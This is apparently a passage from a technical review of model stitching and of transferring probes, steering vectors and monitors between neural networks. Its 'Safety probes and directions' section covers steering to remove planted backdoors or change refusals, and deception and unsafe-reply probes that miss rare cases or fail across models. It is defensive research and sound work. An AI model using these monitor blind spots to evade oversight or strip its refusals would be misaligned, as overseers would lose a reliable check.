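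A second experiment tested whether the map would learn to use a cue that neither network had used. The front network had learned ten ImageNet classes and the end network CIFAR-10, both without added pixels. Athanasiadis and colleagues added the telltale pixels only when they trained the map. They then measured agreement on test images with the usual pixels, and again after swapping the pixel patterns between classes. The swap should hardly matter if the stitched network recognises the objects, so the drop in agreement measures how much it relies on the pixels.

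All four objectives exploited the pixels under ordinary stitching, most of all when each class's pixel had a fixed position. With generated images, the drop was much smaller and often close to zero, again except under hard label matching. In transformers, soft label matching still exploited the pixels somewhat.

Ordinary stitching had suggested that adversarially trained networks are functionally similar to normally trained ones. With generated images, the stricter test showed differences between the two kinds, and pairs of adversarially trained networks agreed more than any other combination. This fits earlier findings by Nanda and colleagues and by Feather and colleagues that normally trained networks tend to be insensitive to differences that vary from one network to another, and that adversarial training reduces this variation.

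Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the experiments on other network designs and on larger images, with broadly similar results, although no objective was best for every design. In one check, they stitched a large vision transformer to itself using soft label matching and generated images, and training failed to find the obvious solution of leaving the activations unchanged. A low score from that combination is therefore not good evidence that two networks differ.

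They also acknowledge that they tested only image classifiers and that, because nobody has a ground truth for functional similarity, they can judge a measure only by whether it gives sensible answers in cases like these. Most generated images are also unlike anything a deployed network will receive, so two plant networks might respond differently to noise and still agree about every real alarm. A low score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that a specification has failed.

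### The form of the map

Training with a stitching objective selects one map from a permitted family, and the choice of family determines, before training, some of the differences between networks that the stitching penalty will ignore. Bansal and colleagues point out that if the family consists of all rotations, for example, the penalty ignores any difference that a rotation can remove.

*Orthogonal* maps, which only rotate and reflect, preserve the distance between every pair of points. They can't collapse a distinction that the new network makes, but they can move it into a direction that the specification doesn't depend on. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the best orthogonal map did as well as the best unrestricted linear map in later layers, so the restriction may reduce performance very little there. Orthogonal maps require both layers to have the same number of coordinates.

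Affine maps can also stretch, shrink or delete a direction, so they can collapse distinctions. A low-rank map must collapse some distinctions whenever the new representation varies in more directions than the map can keep. The rank-k map with the lowest squared error keeps the k directions in which the output of the best full-rank map is largest over the data. For the plant's two-coordinate layer, the best rank-one map gives the dangerous-alarm coordinate a value of about 0.11 for dangerous alarms and 0.10 for harmless ones, instead of 1 and 0. The distinction nearly disappears because so few readings depend on it. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise found that the size of a direction doesn't directly reflect how much information it carries.

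Nonlinear maps can recover information that no affine map can, but they can also do more of the task themselves. A map can also be too simple to connect a network to itself. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) compares networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Its linear map passes on a single summary vector, although the later layers were trained on whole sequences. Networks stitched to themselves this way kept between 29% and 99% of their normal performance, depending on the depth.

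A *round-trip penalty*, like the one Chen and colleagues used, restricts the map less directly, by adding the average of ‖S(T(h)) − h‖² to the objective, where S maps the old representation back to the new one. If this error were zero on every reading, T could not merge any two readings that the new network separates. But the penalty is an average, and deleting the dangerous-alarm coordinate adds only about 0.0009 to it. The penalty also doesn't prevent T from swapping dangerous and harmless alarms, because S can swap them back.

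### A case where training decides

Smith and colleagues' noise stitches had already varied with the starting point of training. The 2023 survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists this starting point as a source of instability, and Mai and colleagues found a striking example in large vision models pretrained on different data.

Mai and colleagues used a small nonlinear map to stitch together DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with text. They tested the result on satellite photographs in 62 categories. They trained the map on the category labels from one of three starting points: random weights, a map trained by direct matching at the join, or a map trained to reproduce the end network's final representation. The table gives the accuracy at three of the six joins.

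| Front → end | Starting point | Layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | Random | 25.1% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| | Direct matching | 33.1% | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| | Final representation | 51.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | Random | 38.7% | 58.3% | 70.1% |
| | Direct matching | 35.8% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| | Final representation | 53.8% | 61.9% | 72.2% |

For comparison, a linear classifier on the final representation scored 46.7% for DINOv2 alone and 53.5% for SigLIP2 alone. With DINOv2 in front, a better starting point doubles the accuracy at layer 2 with the same models and the same form of map. Someone who trained the map only on labels, from random weights, would wrongly conclude that the two models are incompatible there. Mai and colleagues think the signal from the labels has to pass through too many frozen layers before it reaches the map. Direct matching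 reduced the error at the join to about 0.001, but the error in the final representation was much larger, especially when the join was early.

The nonlinear map usually did better than a linear one, most clearly at layer 2 with DINOv2 as the front network, where it scored 51.7% and the linear map scored 26.1%. But more expressive maps didn't always do better. A third kind of map, which adapts one of the front network's own layers and can move information between parts of the image, often did worse than the simpler nonlinear map.

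Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of map into each model on its own to check whether the stitched networks scored high at layer 22 simply because the map had adapted to satellite photographs. DINOv2 then scored 69.9% and SigLIP2 68.9%, both lower than the stitched networks' scores. The researchers conclude that stitching combines the strengths of the two models.

Their breakdown of individual predictions also shows that a better average can hide many new errors. With DINOv2 in front and SigLIP2 at the end, the stitched network corrected 170 of the mistakes that SigLIP2 made with its own map, but it got 124 images wrong that SigLIP2 had got right. That is a net gain of 46 across 1,612 test images, or 2.9 percentage points. By the usual standard, the stitch did better than one that lost nothing, yet it got about one in nine of the end network's correct answers wrong. The test also included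 equal numbers of each category, because Mai and colleagues wanted to exclude the effects of imbalance, so it couldn't show what happens to rare categories.

### Distinctions the task never needs

In the plant network that only detects alarms, the head doesn't use the dangerous-alarm coordinate, so neither hard nor soft label matching constrains what the map does with it. Matching the final representation doesn't protect the coordinate either if the later layers have dropped it. In functional latent alignment, the coordinate affects only the loss term for the join, and training may leave that term poorly satisfied if the map can't satisfy every term at once.

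Direct matching does protect it, at least on average. Let H_new and H_old be matrices with one row of activations per reading, with a column of ones added to H_new to supply the constants. The least-squares map is P = H_new⁺ H_old, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Carrying over a linear probe with weights w then gives

Pw = H_new⁺ (H_old w).

The product H_old w is the list of the old probe's scores, so the carried probe is the same probe the engineers would get by fitting a linear probe on the new network to reproduce those scores. This holds for every w and does not depend on the task labels. If a linear readout of the new network can reproduce the old scores exactly, the carried probe does too.

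Least squares again causes the problem because it minimizes the average error over all readings. Suppose the new network has the same two coordinates as the old one, but its dangerous-alarm coordinate contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its values for dangerous and harmless alarms are still ten standard deviations apart, so the new network distinguishes them almost perfectly. But with 10 dangerous alarms and 100 harmless ones in 10,000 readings, the noise contributes more to the squared error than the dangerous alarms do, and the best map shrinks the coordinate to a twelfth of its size. The carried score then averages 1/6 for dangerous alarms and 1/12 for harmless ones, instead of 1 and 0, so a rule to shut the plant down when the score exceeds 0.5 would never trigger.

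The distinction survives, since a threshold of 1/8 would still separate the two almost perfectly. But the engineers would have to know to change the threshold. If they fitted the map to data in which the three states are equally common, the average scores would be about 0.97 and 0.03, and the original threshold would work. Balancing the data this way requires enough labelled examples of dangerous alarms.

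If the new network itself merges the two alarms, no map can separate them, but the generated inputs could help detect the problem. Engineers could take a reading x, generate readings x′ that the new network represents identically, and compare the old specification's values for x and x′. A large difference would mean that the new network has discarded something the specification depends on. Athanasiadis and colleagues compare only the networks' output probabilities, which would miss the difference if the old head does not use it. Engineers who compared the specification's values instead would still have to check that the plant could produce x′, because the old probe's score on noise may be meaningless.

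## Measurements by subgroup and by feature

A stitching score for a whole dataset doesn't show which distinctions the map kept, however strict the training objective was. Researchers can learn more by scoring each class, concept or feature separately. They scored single networks this way before they scored stitching maps this way.

### Failures hidden in single networks

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The network's overall AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist marked which patients already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with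 a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the network was worse at finding the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Both groups had the same label, "collapsed lung", so nobody could see the difference until the radiologist added a second label. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tried to do without the second label. They clustered the images in each class by the network's representations, treated the clusters as subclasses, and retrained the network to reduce its loss on the worst subclass. This raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 22 percentage points. The method can only help if the representations already separate the subclasses.

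Compression causes a similar problem. Engineers often shrink a network by *pruning*, which means setting many of its weights to zero, and they check that average accuracy has barely changed. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained many pruned and unpruned image classifiers and compared them class by class. Removing half the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point. But in more than a hundred of the 1,000 classes, the change differed significantly from the average, with some classes doing relatively better and others worse. The most affected images were often unusual. In later work on photographs of faces, Hooker and other colleagues found that compression harmed performance most on groups with few training examples.

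Two separately trained networks joined by a map differ much more than a pruned network and its original do, so there is at least as much reason to check a stitched network class by class as a pruned one.

### Affine maps between language models

The most detailed breakdown for stitching maps comes from Chen and colleagues, who fitted affine maps between a small and a large language model from the same family. Let T↑ map the small model's activations up to the large model's layer, and T↓ map the large model's activations down. The training loss is

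L = MSE(T↑(h_small), h_large) + MSE(T↓(h_large), h_small) + α MSE(T↓(T↑(h_small)), h_small) + α MSE(T↑(T↓(h_large)), h_large),

where MSE is the mean squared error over the words and word fragments of ordinary web text. The first two terms are direct matching in each direction. The last two are the round-trip terms, and Chen and colleagues set their weight α to 1. The loss doesn't mention the models' own task, predicting the next word. They left that out to save computation and used it afterwards to judge the maps.

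The table gives the next-word loss in nats. Percentages are relative to the model that supplies the final layers.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Small → large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
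| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.53 (under +1%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the stitched one. That fits GPT-2 with the small model in front, where the stitched loss of 3.08 is almost exactly the small model's own. It doesn't fully explain the Gemma result, where the stitched loss with the 2B model in front is 3.28, worse than either model alone. The map must also be putting the information into a form that the 9B model's later layers use poorly.

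The round trip from the 2B model nevertheless loses less than 1%. This shows very little about the 9B model, so it doesn't establish that the two models hold the same information. The 2B model's layer has 2,304 coordinates and the 9B model's has 3,584, so T↑ has room to store everything it receives, and T↓ only has to recover what T↑ stored. The test doesn't measure anything else the 9B model represents.

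The round trip isn't a good test of a carried specification either. A specification written on the 2B model and used on the 9B model applies T↓ to activations that the 9B model actually produces, whereas the round trip applies T↓ only to the output of T↑. In the plant, T↑ could write the danger signal into a coordinate that the large network never uses, and T↓ could read it back from there. The round trip would then be perfect, but the carried specification would miss every dangerous alarm. The direct-matching terms discourage this, but only slightly for rare alarms.

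Mapping from the large model to the small one and back is more informative than the reverse. The combined matrix, P↓P↑, has 3,584 rows and columns but a rank of at most 2,304, so it deletes at least 1,280 directions. The loss rises by 13%. Some of the deleted directions evidently mattered for predicting the next word, though we can't tell which ones from the rise in loss.

### Probes and steering vectors by concept

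Chen and colleagues broke the results down further with probes. Some of the probes used features found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a list of thousands. A feature might respond to commas in lists, or to words about geometry. For each of eight classification datasets, the researchers picked the 1 to 50 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and transferred them from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one.

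The datasets about programming code and language, for which the carried probes had to be retrained, caused the same problem in GPT-2. The retrained probes used the same carried features, so the features still held the relevant information and only the rule for combining them had stopped working. Engineers with labelled examples from the new model can fix this by retraining, but those who carry a specification across because they have no such labels would be left with a probe that doesn't work, and they couldn't tell this from the average over eight datasets.

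The steering results vary much more. For each of 20 European languages, the researchers subtracted a model's average activation on English text from its average activation on text in that language. They added the resulting vector while the model answered 163 English prompts, and counted the replies in the intended language. The table compares each Gemma model's own vectors with those carried over from the other model. The averages in the last row are calculated from the full list.

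| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Estonian | 28% | 1% | 36% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues divided each carried vector's success rate by that of the receiving model's own vector and capped the result at 1. The ratios cluster near 0 and 1. For vectors carried from the 9B model to the 2B model, the ratios average about 0.42, but no language has a ratio between 0.29 and 0.56. These vectors kept at least 83% of the effect for six languages, including German, French and Spanish, and 29% or less for eleven.

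These vectors were mapped with the down map, whose stitching loss was only 8.3% above the 2B model's own loss. The clearest failure was Czech. Each model's own Czech vector produces Czech about half the time, but the mapped vector produced it in 2% of replies. The loss on web text barely reflected this failure, presumably because the text contains so little Czech.

A breakdown by concept needs the raw scores as well as the ratios, because a ratio can be high when the native vector hardly works. In the 9B model, French counts as a complete success because the carried vector beat a native vector that hardly worked. Polish also counts as one, although both vectors scored only 1%. Latvian vectors failed in the 9B model even without a transfer, so the map may not have caused their failure in the 2B model.

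Steering for other instructions, such as writing in capitals, transferred less well than steering for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the steering vectors for these instructions at the end of a chat prompt, where special formatting markers affect the activations. The maps were not trained on these markers, which don't occur in ordinary web text. Some instructions also had only about ten examples, so their vectors were probably noisy.

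### Semantic and structural features

Languages are a small set of concepts chosen in advance. To compare thousands of features at once, Chen and colleagues sorted them into two types. They took a sentence and had a language model write five others with the same grammar and punctuation but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They called a feature *structural* if it responded to all six sentences, as a feature for the last comma in a list would, and *semantic* if it responded to only some, as a feature for food would.

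They then measured how well each feature kept its role after the transfer. For every word in a sample of text, they multiplied the feature's activity by its direct effect on the prediction of the next word, then correlated the results from before the transfer with those from after it. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features made up most of both the best and the worst cases. A few features of either type seemed to be reversed by the transfer.

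Chen and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to structural features being active more often, which means that losing them adds more to the map's squared error. If a feature is active on a share p of words with strength m, losing it adds roughly pm² to the error, much as a collapse adds pD to the average loss. Losing a comma feature active on one word in 20 therefore adds about 5,000 times as much error as losing an equally strong feature active on one word in 100,000.

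Frequency can't be the only explanation, since many semantic features transferred very well. Chen and colleagues also suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, which would have no counterpart in the smaller model. The division into semantic and structural features is rough. For example, a feature that responds only to the word "But" counts as structural because the rewritten sentences keep that word. A correlation also doesn't show that a feature causes the same behaviour in both models.

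Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier words. After the transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still switched off one head but also helped switch on another. Someone who checked only the head it switched off would have concluded that the feature had transferred correctly.

### Safety probes and directions

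Several groups have moved safety-related directions between models. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, trained maps that carry steering vectors, mainly between smaller and larger models in the same series. They used the transferred vectors to remove planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, and to change whether a model refuses harmful requests. Work from 2026 shows in more detail which concepts transfer.

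Besides truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker transferred a third concept between models: whether a model lacks a correct answer to a question. The transferred probes kept 89–96% of the above-chance performance, compared with 81–91% for the other two concepts, but the transferred steering vectors had only 30–79% of the native vectors' effect. The steering may have been weaker partly because the concept itself differs between models, which agreed only moderately about which questions they couldn't answer.

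These percentages slightly overstate how well the probes perform. If the receiving model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried probe keeps 85% of the part above 0.5, the carried probe's AUROC is 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47, or about 0.90. It therefore ranks about 10% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3% for the model's own probe. On a scale that accounts for AUROC's maximum of 1, Sadeghi and Becker found that the truthfulness and sentiment probes kept 65–79%.

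The maps also fit substantially worse on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, where they explained 13–47% of the variance in the receiving model's activations, compared with 48–70% on neutral text. An engineer who checked only neutral text would have overestimated the fit on the other texts.

Sadeghi and Becker also split wrong answers into two groups by asking each question five more times. They called an error confident if the model repeated the same wrong answer at least four times, and uncertain if it did so at most twice. Steering each of the three models towards "I don't know" with its own vector raised the rate at which it declined to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points on confident errors. An average over all wrong answers would hide how little steering affects confident errors, which are also the ones that asking again won't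 expose. The 30–79% figure for carried vectors covers only uncertain errors.

### Monitors without a learned map

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a few hundred example texts, called *anchors*, and describe every new input by its angle to each anchor:

r_i(x) = arccos[g(x)·g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖)].

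Here a_i is the i-th anchor, and g(x) is the model's activations from all layers joined into one long vector. With 300 anchors, every model, whatever its size, produces 300 numbers per input, so a probe trained on one model's angles can take another model's angles as input. This method has no stitching loss, and its success depends on whether the two models arrange inputs similarly around the anchors.

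On average, the carried probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained the same way on the receiving model. The table shows how much this varied.

| What the probe predicts | Receiving models | Probe trained on the receiving model | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails prompts) | Average of six | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat prompts) | Average of six | 0.875 | 0.836 |
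| Correct option (TruthfulQA, two options) | Average of six | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | Average of four | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | GPT-OSS-20B | about 0.785 | 0.524 |

On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B did about as well as guessing, although a probe trained on that model worked well. The average over the six models obscures this failure. Transfer to GPT-OSS-20B failed in the same way on mathematics, but probes for trivia questions transferred to it with an AUROC of 0.944. Because transfer depended on both the model and the task, Bakker and Louizos had to test each combination.

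AUROC gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, which avoids one weakness of average loss, but the rare class still has to appear in the test. Bakker and Louizos used 200 test prompts per run, and only 1.0% of OLMo-3-7B's replies to the BeaverTails prompts were unsafe, or about two per test. If the replies were independent, about one test in eight would contain no unsafe replies. One of OLMo's three runs had none and had to be left out of the average. For GPT-OSS-20B, with 1.5% unsafe replies, the carried probes averaged an AUROC of 0.575 with a standard error of 0.126, which is too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

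AUROC also averages over every threshold, but a working monitor uses only one. When Bakker and Louizos set the threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of safe replies, the carried safety probes fell further behind than their AUROC suggested.

The rare class was scored separately here, but the kinds of case within it were not. Another model labelled each reply only as safe or unsafe, so a probe could miss one uncommon kind of harm and still get a good score. A single score for "deception" may likewise average over several distinctions. *Rift* (2026) transferred a deception probe between model families and describes the signal as only partly independent of the model and of the way the lie was prompted. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that even within one model, probes for one type of deception often fail on others.

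### Translated embeddings

An *embedding* is a vector that summarises a whole text, for uses such as search. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from one model's space to another's without using the same text in both. Their method learns a shared space and trains the translations to resemble real embeddings, to match the original when translated back, and to preserve the similarities between texts.

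Each translation was scored by its cosine similarity to the embedding that the second model would have given the same text. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For translations from a model called Granite to one called GTE, the average similarity was 0.85 for both tweets and medical records. But the correct text was the nearest match for 95% of the tweets and only 8% of the medical records.

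The medical test had 8,192 candidates instead of 800, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the translation found the right match 95% of the time on ordinary search questions, also with 8,192 candidates. A more likely explanation is that the medical records resemble one another and are unlike the training text, so the translation lands in the right region but loses the details that tell patients apart. A cruder method that Jha and colleagues used for comparison also reached a similarity of 0.85 on the search questions, yet it matched almost none of them correctly. So for this pair of models, a translation can reach a similarity of 0.85 and still lose nearly everything that identifies a text.

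Jha and colleagues also tested whether the translations preserve attributes, such as the diseases mentioned in a medical record. For each translated record, they took the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one was correct. The Granite-to-GTE translations succeeded for 36% of records, compared with 100% for GTE's own embeddings. The researchers mention that translation preserved information about alveolar periostitis, a disease absent from the training text. But the score pools all the diseases and counts one correct match per record as a success, so translations could score 100% by preserving common conditions while losing every rare one.

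### Shared spaces and published interfaces

Two other papers from 2026 connect whole networks. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined Pythia, a transformer, to RWKV, a language model with a quite different design. Both models' activations pass through one learned space. With 5 layers of Pythia in front and 27 layers of RWKV behind, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was not significantly different from that of RWKV alone. But the joined models were much worse at predicting the text of Wikipedia articles, which the connecting network had not seen in training. Kotama and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that the two models share a general system of meaning. They also chose an easy case, since the models split text into the same pieces and have the same width and number of layers.

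In *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, Bagheri (2026) proposes that engineers publish, before training, what the vectors passed between networks must mean and what the receiving network must be able to do with them. In his experiments, networks that were equally good at their own task could not necessarily exchange vectors. A network may encode information in a form that its own later layers can use but another network cannot. Training the networks to represent specified meanings made exchange much more successful, but only for the meanings and kinds of vector he tested.

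Unlike stitching loss, his formal standard requires the receiving network to give the right output for every valid vector and every permitted use, so a network with even one rare error does not meet the standard. He doesn't claim that any of his networks meet it, because experiments can only sample the cases.

### Distinctions without a label

Like the weighted losses, most of these measurements cover only distinctions that someone has labeled, such as those between the 20 languages or between safe and unsafe replies.

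Features from a sparse autoencoder partly avoid this, because the autoencoder finds them without labels. But it is trained to reduce the average squared error of its reconstructions, which again does little to favor features for anything rare. It also leaves some of each activation unexplained. In the Gemma pair, the 2B model's autoencoder left 21% of the variance in that model's activations unexplained. When it was carried over to the 9B model without further training, it left 42% unexplained. If the plant's slow pressure build-ups appear only in the unexplained part, engineers who compare the two networks feature by feature will have no feature to check for them.

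## Interchange interventions between networks

Probe and feature scores measure what information someone can read from a mapped representation, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, researchers copy part of a representation from one run of a network into another and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

### A swap inside one network

An *interchange intervention* replaces some of a network's activations on a *base input* with activations from a *donor input*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers at some location, then adds the third. The test has three steps.

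1. Run the network on the donor input (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at that location.
2. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones.
3. Let the later layers finish, and compare the output with the prediction, 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

Without the swap, the output is 6. If it is still 6 after the swap, the network doesn't use that location for the sum, even if a probe can decode the sum from it. If it is 9, the location probably holds only the first number, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

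*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output. The replacement values come from a real run, because an arbitrary value might have effects that no input could produce. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise suggests that, for neural networks, considering only values that arise in the model may be more natural.

### Learned rotations

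Neural networks rarely represent a concept in a single neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* how this can undermine an interchange intervention. Their example is a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the resulting activations, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

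With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the donor, the base activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and the donor's are 0.60 and 1.28. If the first activation holds the first input, replacing it with the donor's should give "true". But the total after the swap is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is "false". If the researchers first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds exactly one input. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the answer is "true". The network does keep the two inputs separate, but in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

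With representations written as columns, the general formula for this kind of swap is

h′ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_base + D Q h_donor].

Here h_base and h_donor are the network's representations of the two inputs, and h′ is the representation that the later layers receive. Q is a rotation that puts the concept in its own coordinates, and Q⁻¹ reverses the rotation. D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the concept's coordinates and zeros elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, so I − D selects the other coordinates, which keep their base values.

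*Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS) finds Q by training. The researchers write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following and use it to predict the network's output after each of many swaps. They then adjust Q, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network's outputs after the swaps match the predictions.

Geiger and Wu's group tested interchange interventions on a network that reads four objects and decides whether the first pair match if and only if the second pair match. If the network works out each match separately, swapping those intermediate results between inputs should change its answers in predictable ways. With a learned rotation, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% in the first layer, compared with 73% for the best result with unrotated neurons. An alternative hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, scored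 about 50%, which is no better than chance. Both hypotheses explain the network's normal answers perfectly, so only the swaps could distinguish them. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the swaps used in training.

A second experiment, on a language model, shows that a successful swap can be misleading. The researchers found coordinates that seemed to store whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and swapping them worked every time. But they could split those coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the model was storing the two words rather than the relation between them.

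DAS also works on larger models. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues (2023) with extending it to large language models.

### From one network to another

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, uses the same kind of swap to compare two networks. Each network gets its own map into a shared set of coordinates. If network i processes the base input and network j the donor input, the swap is

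h′_i = Q_i⁻¹[(I − D_i)Q_i h_i + D_j Q_j h_j].

Each Q is now a rotation multiplied by a single number, because one network's activations may be larger than the other's. D_i and D_j select the coordinates that hold the concept in each network. If the networks have different widths, Grant pads the donor's part with zeros or drops the unused coordinates at the end.

A stitching map goes from one network to another, so comparing every pair of ten networks in both directions takes 90 maps. Model Alignment Search needs only ten, one per network, though Grant tested it on only two networks at a time.

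Two networks allow four kinds of swap: from the first to the second, from the second to the first, and within each. Grant trains the maps on all four and reports the lowest IIA. If the four scores were 98%, 97%, 96% and 55%, the reported result would be 55%, whereas the average would be about 87%. The lowest score is still an average over all swaps of that kind, so a rare failure may barely affect it.

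The swaps within each network restrict which information the maps can use. Suppose the new network at the plant has a coordinate that rises during dangerous alarms, but its later layers multiply that coordinate by zero. An ordinary stitching map can still pass the coordinate's information to the old network. The stitched network will then distinguish the two alarms using information that the new network ignores.

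Grant's algebra makes the same point. In the shared coordinates, a stitching map computes each value for the receiving network as

z₂ = Σ x_k z₁,k,

where z₁,k is the front network's k-th coordinate and x_k is its weight in the map. The sum runs over all the coordinates, including those that have no effect on the front network's behaviour. If one of them happens to predict the right answer, training will give it weight.

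Model Alignment Search also requires the same coordinates to work inside the new network. Swapping a coordinate that the network's later layers ignore leaves its output unchanged, which lowers the within-network score. Keeping the number of swapped coordinates small further discourages including ignored directions, because they take up places that could hold information the network uses. Grant calls this a soft constraint and does not guarantee that it removes all the irrelevant activity.

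How much this matters depends on what the engineers want to do with the map. A monitor only has to read the danger signal, so a coordinate that the network ignores may be good enough. But if the engineers want to change the network's behaviour, writing to that coordinate won't work, because the network doesn't use it.

### Networks that count

Grant's main experiments use networks trained to count. Each network reads a row of 1 to 20 object symbols, with each number equally common, followed by a trigger symbol. It must then output one response for each object, followed by an end symbol. If the base run has read two objects and the donor run five, a successful swap should make the receiving network behave as though it had read five. A swap counts as correct only if the network gets every predictable symbol after it right.

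Some of the networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry a single vector of activations from one symbol to the next, and others were two-layer transformers, which can look back at every earlier symbol. Both types had 128 coordinates. Grant trained two networks from different random starting weights for each version of the task, plus two more for comparisons between networks of the same type. All were more than 99.99% accurate, so task performance could not explain any differences between them.

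Swaps between GRUs that differed only in their starting weights worked well. Grant then varied how much information the maps could carry. Model Alignment Search needed about four coordinates, as did DAS within a single network. An ordinary stitching map was nearly perfect at rank two, where it could pass on only two numbers at a time.

The stitching score came from a single direction and the Model Alignment Search score from the worst of four, but this can't be the whole explanation, because DAS also used one direction and needed four coordinates. Grant's algebra suggests that the stitching map may have used directions that the front network doesn't use. Stitching was also an easier task, because it replaces the whole vector and so needs only one workable representation for each count. A partial swap leaves the rest of the base representation in place, so the swapped coordinates have to override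 anything there that still indicates the old count. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

The results disagreed in a different way when Grant compared a GRU with a transformer. The two networks' hidden states were fairly similar by both CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the distances between inputs in one network with the distances in the other, but the swaps mostly failed. Earlier work suggests this is because these transformers, unlike a GRU, which has only its running state to track the count, recompute the count at each step by looking back at the symbols. Changing the representation at one position therefore doesn't change the count at the next.

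The failed swaps therefore show that the two networks use the count differently, not that the transformer lacks a representation of it. A probe transferred from one network to the other might still read the count correctly, but a transferred steering vector would probably have little lasting effect. For such cases, Grant has a variant of the intervention that swaps the representations at every position from the start of the sequence to a chosen point.

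RSA can also understate similarity. It gave a low score for the input layers of two GRUs, although swaps between those layers worked. When Grant correlated the distances themselves rather than their ranks, the score rose almost to its maximum, so the low score was partly due to the use of rank correlation.

### Different kinds of number

The swaps can also target a single concept. Grant trained GRUs on versions of the task in which the number of responses was the remainder after dividing the count by four, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of three. DAS could swap a number within each of these networks. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks were less successful, so the networks apparently represented number differently.

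A further experiment used GRUs trained on arithmetic sequences such as "3 4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18, − 5 = 13", in which the first 3 gives the number of operations that follow. Such a network must track both the number of operations remaining and the running total. Grant tried to swap each with the count in an object-counting network. The swap worked for the number of operations remaining, but much less well for the running total.

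Part of that difference came from the range of values, since the running total can go up to 20 and the operations remaining only up to 10. When Grant restricted the totals to between 1 and 10, the swaps worked much better, though still not as well as for the operations remaining. Grant reads this as consistent with the networks using one kind of representation for counting steps and another for calculating. A map used to carry a goal across may therefore work for "five left to do" but not for "a total of five", and a good score on small values doesn't guarantee one on large values.

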